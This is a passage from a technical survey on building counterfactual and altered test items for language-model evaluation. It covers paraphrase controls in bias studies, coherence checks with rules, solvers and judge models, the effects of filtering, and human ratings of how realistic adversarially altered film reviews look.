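Yang and colleagues also repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 study of whether language models deny pain treatment more often to some groups. It has 50 patient descriptions with blanks for race, gender and name. The researchers filled in the blanks for eight groups and compared all 28 pairs of groups, using GPT-2 Large, the small model from the original study. They found five significant differences, compared with seven in the original. In three of the five, Asian men were denied treatment more often than the other group.

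For each pair, the researchers also paraphrased one group's descriptions, changing the text as much as switching the group would have. The paraphrase produced a significant shift in 18 of the 28 pairs, including four of the five where the groups differed. They conclude that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to the prompt.

This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. A change of group and a paraphrase can both have significant effects even when one effect is much larger than the other, so the difference between them has to be tested directly. The researchers ran such a test for black and white men and for Asian and white men, and found no effect of race on GPT-2 beyond that of the paraphrase. But neither pair was among the five with significant differences in the repeat.

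### Changes in one direction

The share of changed answers can hide an effect because it doesn't count shifts in the model's confidence that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. It also doesn't show the direction of the changes. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 10% of decisions, the corrected effect is zero, even if every change after the swap goes against women and the changes after the paraphrase go both ways.

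To capture changes in confidence, Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. If $P$ is the distribution for the original item, $Q$ the distribution for the altered one and $M$ their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02. In the researchers' simulations, the measure reliably detected moderate effects that the share of changed answers nearly always missed.

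They used regression to measure the direction of the effect. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making a biography female lowered the model's odds of "professor" by nearly 40% on average. The model was usually so confident that this shift rarely changed its answer.

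The choice of measure also matters for their test of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. None of the 14 group comparisons exceeded the paraphrase control, although describing a person as black instead of white multiplied the larger Llama model's odds of a "yes" by about 2.7 on average. The tests compared only the size of the changes, so they cannot rule out that the demographic edits shifted decisions consistently in one direction while the paraphrases shifted them in both.

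The paraphrases may be imperfect controls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a clinical case can shift its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. That would raise the control rate and hide real effects, so a corrected effect near zero does not prove that the fact had no influence. Probability-based measures also require access that the makers of some commercial models do not provide.

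### Whether the kind of control edit matters

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) report evidence that models react in much the same way to different kinds of harmless edit. If so, a tester need not worry much about which kind to use. The researchers ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, presenting every example in 24 ways that kept its meaning, including paraphrases, random strings, tabs in place of spaces, and different numbers of worked examples. In an analysis of variance, these choices had only a minor effect on performance. The researchers suggest that the variations are largely interchangeable ways of adding noise.

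How well a model did on a dataset mattered far more. It explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, the share of examples on which a model gave the same answer all 24 times. On film reviews, where the models scored 95% to 97%, consistency was between 81% and 94%. If errors had fallen at random across the 24 versions, it would have been between 33% and 54%. A control edit therefore has to use the same items as the target edit, because a control rate from easy items would be too low for hard ones.

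The finding about interchangeable noise has limits. The corrected effect depends on individual answers, and two edits can change different numbers of these while leaving average accuracy unchanged. Romanou and colleagues looked at the worst edit of each kind and found that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance much more than paraphrases did. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light edits that preserved meaning, so their results do not show that a contradiction acts like ordinary noise.

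### Names that do not fit the patient

Changing a patient's gender but not their name can create a contradiction. Young and Matthews (2026) tested this in *EQUITRIAGE* with hospital records from Boston. They wrote 9,346 pairs of emergency cases with invented first names and had five models rate each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In the main test, they changed both the gender and the name, so that Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man. For two models, they also changed the gender alone, which made Keisha a man, and the name alone, which made her Aaliyah. The table shows how often the ratings changed and how many times the woman received the less urgent rating for each time the man did.

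| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1, changed ratings | DeepSeek-V3.1, women to men | Gemini 3 Flash, changed ratings | Gemini 3 Flash, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only (name no longer fits) | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only (same gender) | 9.9% | – | 18.5% | – |
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |

Gemini changed far more ratings when only the gender changed, leaving a mismatched name, than when the name changed too. Young and Matthews suggest that a fitting name stabilises the ratings, but they ran the single changes through a different online service from the combined one, and that alone could explain the gap. Changing Keisha to Aaliyah creates no mismatch, yet it altered almost as many ratings as making Keisha a man. Removing the name and gender, again through the other service, changed 18.0% of ratings.

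For each model, the gender-only and name-only versions ran through the same service. Changing the gender altered more ratings than changing the name did, by 0.7 percentage points for Gemini and 1.1 for DeepSeek. These differences combine the effects of gender and the mismatch, so they offer little evidence that the mismatch alone often changed a rating.

The mismatch between name and gender may have affected the direction of DeepSeek's changes. The tilt against women was weaker when the name no longer fitted the gender (1.57) than when it did (2.15). The old name may have partly offset the effect of the new gender, or a fitting name may have made the gender more prominent.

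Young and Matthews also ran a control test, though they did not use it for this purpose. They removed the name, age and gender from both versions of every case and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". By their description, this leaves two identical texts, so any difference in the ratings should be chance variation. The last column gives the rate of differing ratings in the main test minus the rate in this control.

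| Model | Gender and name swapped (%) | Identical texts (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 | −0.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | 63.5 | −19.7 |

Young and Matthews treated any rate above 5% as more than chance and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. On this comparison, the share of changed ratings supports that conclusion only for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano. The control is an imperfect match because removing a patient's age may make the case harder to rate, which could explain why Nemotron varied even more on identical texts.

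DeepSeek's results show why the direction of changes needs a separate check. Its corrected effect is almost zero, so the swap hardly affected how many ratings changed, but it did affect which patient came off worse. In the main test, ratings changed against women more than twice as often as against men, while on the identical texts they changed equally often in both directions.

### Checking that the model understood the change

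Some altered items change the rules of a task instead of a fact in a passage. A tester might ask for sums in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the number after 18 is 20. A model that fails may be unable to add in an unfamiliar base, or may not understand what base 9 means.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) separates these explanations with comprehension checks, simple questions about the changed rules. In the base 9 example, a check could ask which number follows 18. If a model passes such checks but does much worse than on the ordinary task, the paper takes the gap as evidence that the model's general ability to do the task is limited. GPT-4 usually showed this pattern. If a model fails the checks, misunderstanding could explain the gap. The paper argues that the gap was often informative even then, because some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

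A dispute about analogies shows what such a check can settle. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had reported that language models could solve many kinds of analogy without worked examples. *Response* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 was reasoning or reciting its training data by giving it letter-string problems in an invented alphabet. In the ordinary alphabet, a typical problem changes "a b c" to "a b d", and the model has to change "i j k" in the same way, to "i j l". The invented alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, so if "x y l" changes to "x y k", "w b f" should become "w b z". The paper argued that a model with a general ability should do about as well in any alphabet. It also gave the problems to people to confirm that the problems were valid.

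In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to two such challenges. They argued that critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and presented evidence that language models could also solve problems in rearranged alphabets.

The invented alphabet requires the model to find each letter in an unfamiliar list and read off its neighbour, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the list rather than from poor analogical reasoning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore added comprehension checks, which asked GPT models which letter or symbol came next or before in alphabets with up to 20 letters out of place and in alphabets made of symbols. The models were generally accurate, so misunderstanding the new order probably does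 not explain most of their wrong answers on the analogies.

A model that passes such a check can still slip on an analogy, because the check covers only one step through the alphabet and an analogy can require several. If a model finds the next letter 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four steps right only about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$). A closer control would require the same number of steps without any analogy, for example by asking for the letter after each of four given letters. The tester could then subtract the loss of accuracy on that task from the loss on the analogies.

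### Changing the fact and the coherence separately

A paraphrase leaves an item coherent, so subtracting the effect of the paraphrase removes the model's general sensitivity to wording but not its reaction to any contradiction that the target edit created. To measure that reaction, a tester has to vary the fact and the coherence of the context separately.

Elin Strand's biography can provide all four versions. The original and the complete revision are coherent. Swapping their years of birth produces two incoherent passages, the original text with 1921 and the revised text with 1931. Suppose a tester does this for many invented biographies and asks which year of birth each passage gives. The scores below are invented.

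| Stated year | Rest of the passage fits | Rest of the passage contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1931) | 90% | 72% |
| New (1921) | 84% | 66% |

The effect of changing the year is the average difference between the rows:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(90 - 84) + (72 - 66)\big] = 6 \text{ points}.$$

The effect of incoherence is the average difference between the columns:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(90 - 72) + (84 - 66)\big] = 18 \text{ points}.$$

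A benchmark that replaced only the year would measure a robustness gap of 24 points (90% versus 66%), but 18 of those points come from the contradictions. Differences in wording cannot explain the 18 points, because the two incoherent passages contain exactly the same material as the two coherent ones, combined differently.

The two effects don't always add up. If the score for the new year in a contradictory passage were 56% instead of 66%, a contradiction would lower the score by 18 points with the original year and by 28 with the new one. A single average would hide the larger drop when both changes are made, so the tester should report all four scores. If the passages described real people instead of invented ones, the difference between the rows would also include the effect of any conflict with facts the model learned in training.

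For each patient, *EQUITRIAGE* has three of the four combinations of name and gender: Keisha as a woman, Keisha as a man and DeShawn as a man. Adding DeShawn as a woman and running all four through the same service would separate the effect of a mismatched name from the effects of the name and the gender.

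## Checking the coherence of altered items

Comparing coherent and contradictory versions of a passage shows how much contradictions lower a score, but it is usually better to keep contradictions out of the test. Benchmark makers have tried several ways to do this, and each misses a different kind of flaw.

### Written rules and a solver

Tighidet and colleagues built MemoReason from Wikipedia introductions about famous subjects, which were probably in most models' training data. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 first marked every name, number and date that could be replaced and assigned each to one of 14 types, such as person, place, award or legal instrument. Each type has attributes that must agree wherever they appear, such as a person's name, age, nationality and gendered words, or a law's title and reference code. With one catch-all type, a program could replace a university with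 a newspaper and leave a fluent sentence that makes no sense. Very fine types would have created many rare categories for which replacements are hard to find.

The agent also drafted rules for each document. Some cover sums, ranges and the order of events, and others cover grammar. For instance, the number in "among the 10 selected players" must be at least two.

Elin Strand's biography shows how such rules work together. Let $b$ be her year of birth, $o$ Olav's, and $f$ the year their father died. Let $s$, $j$, $r$ and $d$ be the years in which she started school, joined the shipyard, retired and died, $a_s$, $a_j$, $a_r$ and $a_d$ her stated ages at those events, and $n$ her years at the shipyard. The rules are

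$$s = b + a_s, \quad j = b + a_j, \quad r = b + a_r, \quad d = b + a_d,$$
$$r = j + n, \quad o < b, \quad f - b \le 13.$$

The last one is an editor's reading of "too young to work", with 13 as an assumed limit.

A mixed-integer linear programming solver finds values that satisfy a list of such equations and inequalities, using whole numbers where necessary. MemoReason uses one to choose new numbers and dates. For Elin, a valid solution has Olav born in 1930 and Elin in 1934. She starts school in 1941 aged 7, loses her father in 1945, joins the shipyard in 1954 aged 20, retires in 1997 aged 63 after 43 years, and dies in 2012 aged 78. Her year of birth can change without breaking a rule only if the other dates and ages change with it.

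The solver enforces only the rules it is given. If nobody turns "too young to work" into a limit on $f - b$, a solution can make Elin 22 when her father dies, even though the document still says she was sent to live with an aunt. Tighidet and colleagues aimed to encode only the factual relations that a document needs to stay logically consistent.

Names need different checks. For each document, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed invented names that were pronounceable, suited the type of thing being named and matched any related words, such as the word for a city's inhabitants. The researchers then searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names did not already exist.

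Fifteen people reviewed the agent's work, with at least two independent reviewers for each document. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes. The annotation took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. An audit found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the team corrected them.

Annotators also looked for descriptions that fit only one real person. If a passage calls an invented athlete "the greatest sprinter", the new name conflicts with what a model has learned about a real athlete. The annotators made such phrases vaguer unless the document's structure depended on them.

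### Results with full and partial replacement

Nine models answered 1,200 questions about the original documents and ten altered versions of each. The replacements change the answer to a third of the questions and leave it the same for another third. The rest ask for something the document does not contain. The table shows five of the models. Its last column covers questions whose answers change and that require arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference.

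| Model | Original documents (%) | Everything replaced (%) | Gap (points) | Drop on reasoning questions with changed answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 6.6 |

On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, all statistically significant drops. The largest drop on any one question type was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on inference. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse. If invented names simply made a passage harder to follow, scores on these questions should have fallen too, although the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

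Llama's overall gap between original and altered items is small partly because it did poorly on the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap looks modest, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Reasoning before answering did not close the gap. On the reasoning questions, the version of OLMo 3 7B that reasons first scored 15.0 points higher than the version that doesn't on the originals, but only 12.6 points higher on the altered ones.

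Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to altered reasoning questions matched the original answer. In the tests by Longpre and colleagues, which replaced only the answer, models gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The models and measures differ, but replacing everything also removes the clues that point to the original answer. For example, a passage about an invented agency's invented Moon mission contains little that would lead a model to answer "Neil Armstrong".

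Tighidet and colleagues then replaced only a random subset of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Every partly altered document still satisfied all its rules, so broken sums and reversed dates cannot explain the dip.

The researchers attribute it to conflict with facts the model has memorized. A half-altered document keeps real names but makes new claims about them, such as Neil Armstrong flying with an invented crew in the wrong year. Full replacement removes that conflict and leaves only the effect of unfamiliar material. This explanation fits the shape of the curve, though the experiment does not test it separately. It also implies that a passage can pass every internal check and still be harder for a model because it conflicts with what the model has memorized.

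### Language models as checkers

Rules work well for checking documents full of numbers and dates. They are harder to write for a passage that argues for a claim, so some benchmark makers have a language model check each passage instead.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, the newest from September 2024, on about 4,900 questions with accompanying passages. Some passages lack the answer, some contain two conflicting answers, and some support a false one. One false passage, which describes iron-like compounds that make wood magnetic, is paired with the question of why a tree branch floats on water. Larger models were not necessarily more faithful to the text.

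A separate language model checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. Support for other answers matters because leftover evidence for the old answer can lead a model back to it. The passage about magnetic wood, for example, would fail the check if it also mentioned that wood is buoyant. The entailment check that Xie and colleagues used did not test for support for other answers.

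People reviewed two of the three kinds of item. For the passages with conflicting answers, three paid workers judged whether each item met both requirements, and a majority vote left 1,500 items. A similar vote on the passages without an answer left 2,400, with over 98% agreement among the reviewers.

The check for the 1,000 false science passages was simpler and required every word of the answer to appear in the passage. In a pilot study, it agreed almost perfectly with human judgements. On its own, it would accept a passage stating that wood is not magnetic, so the language model's earlier check is needed to remove such cases.

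The items with two answers are incoherent on purpose. Ming and colleagues joined each original passage to an altered one. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other, and the correct response is "conflict". The test is meant to measure whether a model can detect this contradiction, but the same contradiction would be a flaw in a test of whether a model can read a name from a page.

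### Following an edit through or keeping it small

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* alters medical cases for use as training data rather than as a test, but the altered cases must also be coherent. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces text at a place marked by words that must occur only once in that section of the case, so that a program can apply the edit without ambiguity. Further edits update any statements that repeat the original fact or directly contradict the new one.

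After a program applies the edits, experts assisted by Claude Opus 4.6 check that the result is medically coherent and contains no contradictions or hints at the answer. This review could catch a treatment left over from the original item that the mechanical checks miss.

An early prototype from the same project, which used intensive-care records, shows why someone has to read the altered records. A model proposed a blood glucose of 150 and a heart rate of 80, but a template added these numbers to the original values, so glucose went from 111 to 261 and heart rate from 69 to 149 beats a minute. The finished record had a valid format even though it contained these errors and contradicted the proposal's prediction that the patient would die.

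Experts still have to decide how much conflict between findings a case can contain. One edit in the dataset makes a scan more alarming by adding signs of bone destruction, but keeps the reassuring findings from the tissue sample. Test results sometimes disagree in real patients, and the example is meant to teach a model to weigh them against each other.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* has almost the opposite requirement. Its check allows only a single local substitution, because the simulated user's later correction must undo the whole edit. If a user first asks for a restaurant "in New York with a garden" and then changes this to "in Brooklyn", it is unclear whether the garden still matters.

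This check constrains the form of the substitution but doesn't establish that the new value is possible. In one of the paper's example messages, a user says that a regular hexagon can be divided into eight equilateral triangles. It can be divided into six equal ones but not eight, yet replacing "six" with "eight" would still pass as a single local substitution.

For extra details that should not affect the final answer, the paper instead has a reference model answer the final question with and without them, and normally keeps the item only if the two answers match. A tester could check a control edit in the same way. Matching answers show only that the edit made no difference to one model, not that it cannot affect the right answer.

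### Facts with no remembered answer

Even careful editing cannot remove a conflict between a new fact and a model's memory, but a tester can avoid the conflict by altering facts about fictional things instead.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied which source models favour when two sources disagree. They used 373 people, places, organisations and other entities from NeoQA, a 2025 dataset by Glockner and colleagues. The entities are fictional but follow real calendars, units and other ordinary principles. They changed one attribute at a time to produce an equally plausible alternative, moving numerical values by up to 20% or by a fixed amount. A suitable profession often depends on a person's other attributes, so a language model proposed alternatives for each entity separately.

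One of the researchers then checked every alternative and removed highly implausible ones, such as a married child. The researchers never altered gender or spouse, because these interact strongly with other attributes. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions.

Both versions are fictional, so a model has no remembered answer to favour. The researchers also presented both as tables, to rule out effects of writing style, and tested each pair in both orders. They then measured how much the model's preference for version $A$ changed when the prompt named a source for each version:

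$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

The subtraction works like a control edit. If $A$ is slightly more believable than its rival, any resulting preference for $A$ should appear in both terms and largely cancel.

All 13 open models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Eleven of them preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference.

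Tests that use fictional entities cannot measure how a model handles a claim that contradicts what it learned in training. Leaving out gender and spouse also excludes facts that many others depend on, where a careless edit would do the most damage.

Other benchmarks use conflicts that already exist. *WikiContradict*, from 2024, contains Wikipedia passages that contradict one another. *WhoQA*, from the same year, uses questions about a property of people or things that share a name, so different articles support different answers. Nobody edited these passages to create the conflict, so they contain no leftover facts from an earlier version.

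The two kinds of conflict need different responses. If two Wikipedia passages give different dates for one event, at least one is wrong, but if two people with the same name were born in different towns, both articles can be right, and a good answer gives both towns or asks which person the question is about. Scoring the second kind as if only one answer could be correct would repeat the ambiguity that inflated the preference for memory in Su and colleagues' benchmark. A tester who relies on existing conflicts also can't choose which fact differs or which version was in a model's training data.

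### What an accepted item can still contain

Suppose a tester changes only Elin Strand's year of birth, from 1931 to 1921, and asks when she was born. The table shows how the checks described so far apply to this item.

| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ages must match dates | Reject | She would be 17 in 1938, and the text gives 7 |
| The passage supports the answer | Accept | The first sentence gives 1921 |
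| The passage supports no other answer | Depends on the judge | Subtracting her age from a date gives 1931 |
| The words of the answer appear | Accept | The text contains "1921" |
| Only one value has changed | Accept | The edit replaced one year |
| The edit is plausible | Accept | Many people were born in 1921 |

An entailment check cannot replace a coherence check, because a passage can support an answer and still contradict itself, as the one about black snow did. In classical logic, contradictory statements entail every other statement.

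Checking coherence directly takes more work. A passage of 20 sentences contains 190 pairs of sentences, and comparing every pair would still miss a contradiction that involves three sentences, such as a total in one that does not equal the sum of the figures in two others.

*Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) shows a different limitation of plausibility ratings. The study gave six models 150 medical examination questions. For each question, a model had to make the smallest realistic change that would turn a specified wrong option into the right one, then answer the altered question. A judge model rated the plausibility of the change from 1 (impossible) to 5 (common).

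In one question, a 24-year-old man has had loose stools for six weeks, and the correct answer is the finding most specific to his condition. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman. The edit received the top score of 5 because a female patient is entirely believable. The study still classed it as invalid because the task was to move the model's answer to a specified option, and the edit did not do so.

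One edit that the study classed as valid scored only 4. It raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The editor also updated the weight in pounds, which a single substitution would have left unchanged.

Of the 900 attempts, 672 were invalid. In 385 of these, the altered case still led to the original answer, and in 175 the edit changed too much. The study labelled none of the 672 implausible. The models may have proposed only believable changes, or the judge may have been too lenient. No clinician reviewed the ratings, so the study cannot separate these explanations. GPT-4o mini gave 837 of the 900 ratings, so it rated at least 87 of its own 150 edits.

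In a separate test of demographic bias, the same researchers added phrases such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" to the start of each question. One question already described a 25-year-old woman, so the altered item gave the patient two ages and, in the male versions, two sexes. MedGemma 27B changed its answer to this question for four of the six phrases. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and call the method a stress test. Overall, 20.3% of answers changed, but some of those changes may have been reactions to contradictions. A rule that compared the stated ages would have caught the one in this question.

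The verdict can also depend on which model is the judge. *Truth or Twist?*, a 2025 paper on edits meant to change a text's label, found that judge models disagreed about whether the edits had succeeded. Judges that were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits, and had no special training for the task, came closest to human judgements but still differed from them considerably. It is therefore better to have one model write the items and another approve them than to use the same model for both, but this does not replace human review.

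### The style of generated text

When people wrote the original passages and a language model wrote the altered ones, an altered passage may be recognisable by its style even if it is coherent. A classifier can test for this. MemoReason largely avoids the problem because its templates keep most of the original wording. Its invented names mark the altered documents as fiction, but a model cannot work out who did what in a passage just by recognising it as fiction.

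*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* generates most of its user messages from fixed rules and stock openings, and the paper acknowledges that they may be more uniform than real ones. To make the wording more natural, a language model rewrites each message. A program then checks that the rewrite keeps the numbers, names, quotations and other critical details. If any are missing, the model is given a list of them and tries again. If the second attempt also fails, the program uses the original message.

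A tester could use this method to give original and altered items the same style, by having one model rewrite both and checking that each rewrite keeps the item's facts. But a check for missing details would not detect added ones, so a rewrite could still introduce a contradiction.

### What filtering removes

Every check discards items, and the ones that remain may not represent the original set. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* keeps only tasks with several separate details that a user could reveal or correct, and describes these tasks as challenging. From each source dataset, FaithEval kept about 240 items for the passages without an answer and 150 for the passages with conflicting answers.

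Filtering can change a robustness gap even if the model and the edits stay the same. Suppose a benchmark contains several kinds of item. Let $w_k$ be the share of kind $k$ before filtering, $p_k$ the fraction of that kind that passes, and $G_k$ the model's gap on it. If the check does not favour easy or hard items within each kind, the gap on the remaining items is

$$G_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k\, G_k}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k}.$$

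In an invented example, half the passages are short and half are long. The model's gap is 5 points on the short ones and 20 on the long ones, so the average is 12.5. Long passages have more dependent facts, so only 40% of them pass a coherence check, compared with 90% of the short ones. The gap on the remaining items is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 20}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 9.6 \text{ points}.$$

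The model now seems more robust because the check removed many of the long passages, which were harder for the model. If the long passages had been easier, removing them would have widened the gap.

Another problem with filters that depend on the model being tested, like those of Xie and colleagues, is that each model is given a different test.

If a benchmark reports the pass rate $p_k$ for each kind of item $k$, readers can restore the original proportions by weighting each remaining item by $1/p_k$. This works only if the remaining items resemble the discarded ones of the same kind. It also cannot restore a kind that the makers excluded altogether, such as the changes of gender and spouse that Schuster and colleagues left out.

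## Human ratings of realism

Rules, solvers and judge models can reject an altered item that contradicts itself, but they do not show whether people would think the item is real. Testers have to ask people that, and their ratings depend heavily on what they see and what they already know about the edits.

### Guessing, rating and choosing

In a guessing test, raters read originals and altered items in random order and say whether each is original or altered. Let $h$ be the share of altered items that they call altered, and $f$ the share of originals that they call altered by mistake. With equal numbers of both, their accuracy is

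$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h + (1 - f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f).$$

If raters suspect 60% of the altered items ($h = 0.6$) and 20% of the originals ($f = 0.2$), they are right 70% of the time on an equal mix of the two. The difference $h - f$, which is 0.4 here, estimates a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two kinds of item.

Raters can instead score each item on a scale, for instance from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly real). A scale shows how sure each rater is, but one rater may give a 3 to an item that another, equally sure, would give a 4. An average of 3.4 for the altered items is hard to interpret unless the same raters have also scored some originals.

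In a forced choice, raters see two items and pick the more realistic one. A rater who distrusts everything still has to choose, so general suspicion doesn't favor either item. Hsieh and colleagues used this format to compare old and new captions, and some tests of AI agents use it too.

All of these formats need to include originals, because people asked to look for tampering will report it even in unaltered items. Without originals, a tester can't tell whether the edits or the question made raters suspicious. The raters also must not know which items are altered, because someone who knows where an edit is can usually think of a reason it looks wrong. If raters see the original next to the altered version, they can spot the change even when nothing about the altered version is odd.

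### Film reviews with swapped words

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that make such examples by swapping words for synonyms until a classifier's label changes. The swaps are supposed to preserve the meaning, so the new label counts as an error. But when one program, TextFooler, changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", BERT's label changed from negative to positive, which may be correct for the new wording.

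The researchers asked paid online workers whether single sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 words, were real or computer-altered. TextFooler had made the altered sentences. The table shows all 2,000 answers.

| Sentence | Called real | Called computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Altered | 430 | 570 |

The workers were right 69.2% of the time, so $h - f$ is 0.384. They called most sentences real, but 75.4% of the sentences they called altered were in fact altered. They evidently noticed some edits and missed others. A standard model of such judgements assumes that impressions are normally distributed with equal spread. Under that model, the same workers would have got about 78% right in a forced choice between an original and an altered sentence. Accuracies from the two formats are therefore not comparable.

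An attentive reader might do better than 69.2%. The workers earned 5 cents a sentence, and the researchers did not include easy sentences to catch careless answers, though they recommend doing so in future surveys. If a fifth of the answers were random guesses, the rest would need to be only 74% accurate to give the same overall accuracy. The dataset's makers had also lowercased every review and separated the punctuation from the words, so even the originals looked processed.

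In a separate task, workers saw both versions of a text and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", as earlier studies had, because people tend to say yes when two sentences share most of their words, even if a single different word reverses the meaning.

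### A larger study with nine programs

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 adults altered reviews from nine word-swapping programs, each review at most 50 words long. Each participant first read five altered texts shuffled with five unrelated originals. The researchers told participants that a program had replaced some words in the altered texts, but not how it chose the replacements. For each text, participants decided whether the review was positive or negative, rated its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. Later they looked for the changed words in more altered texts, this time knowing how many there were.

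The table shows the results for six of the programs.

| Source of the text | Intended label kept (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Changed words found when told how many (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 45.3 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 39.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 54.7 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 |
| All nine programs | 71.9 | 60.3 | 52.4 |
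| Originals | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

The same correction applies to suspicion. Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, a difference of 38.9 points. That is almost the same as the 38.4-point difference in Morris and colleagues' figures, although the participants were different and the programs more varied.

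When participants suspected a text but did not know how many words had changed, they found 45.3% of the changed words. This measure counts only the changed words they found, so participants could raise it by marking more words without getting better at spotting the edits. The later task avoids this problem by fixing the number of words to mark.

Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, and the researchers balanced lightly and heavily edited texts, so the 60.3% doesn't describe the programs' ordinary output. People with a professional command of English detected altered texts more accurately (64.6%) than the other two groups (54.8% and 57.0%), one of which was native and bilingual speakers.

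Suspicion was much more strongly associated with unclear meaning than with the choice of program. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The paper also reports that people were less likely to suspect texts with grammar errors, a surprising result that may come from the wording of the question. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the results table uses "yes" and "no" the same way, participants suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical texts and 44.6% of the grammatical ones, which is the opposite of what the paper reports.

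### Whether the item looks real and whether its answer is right

In this study, texts that seemed realistic were not always valid. People suspected BAE's texts less often than those of most other methods, but gave them the intended label barely more often than they would have by guessing. They suspected Kuleshov's texts more often but nearly always understood them as intended. A tester who selected items by realism alone would prefer BAE's texts, many of which would have the wrong label.

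Realism ratings don't establish whether an item is valid, meaning that its marked answer is correct for the current version of the item. A valid math problem must also be solvable, with enough consistent information to determine one answer.

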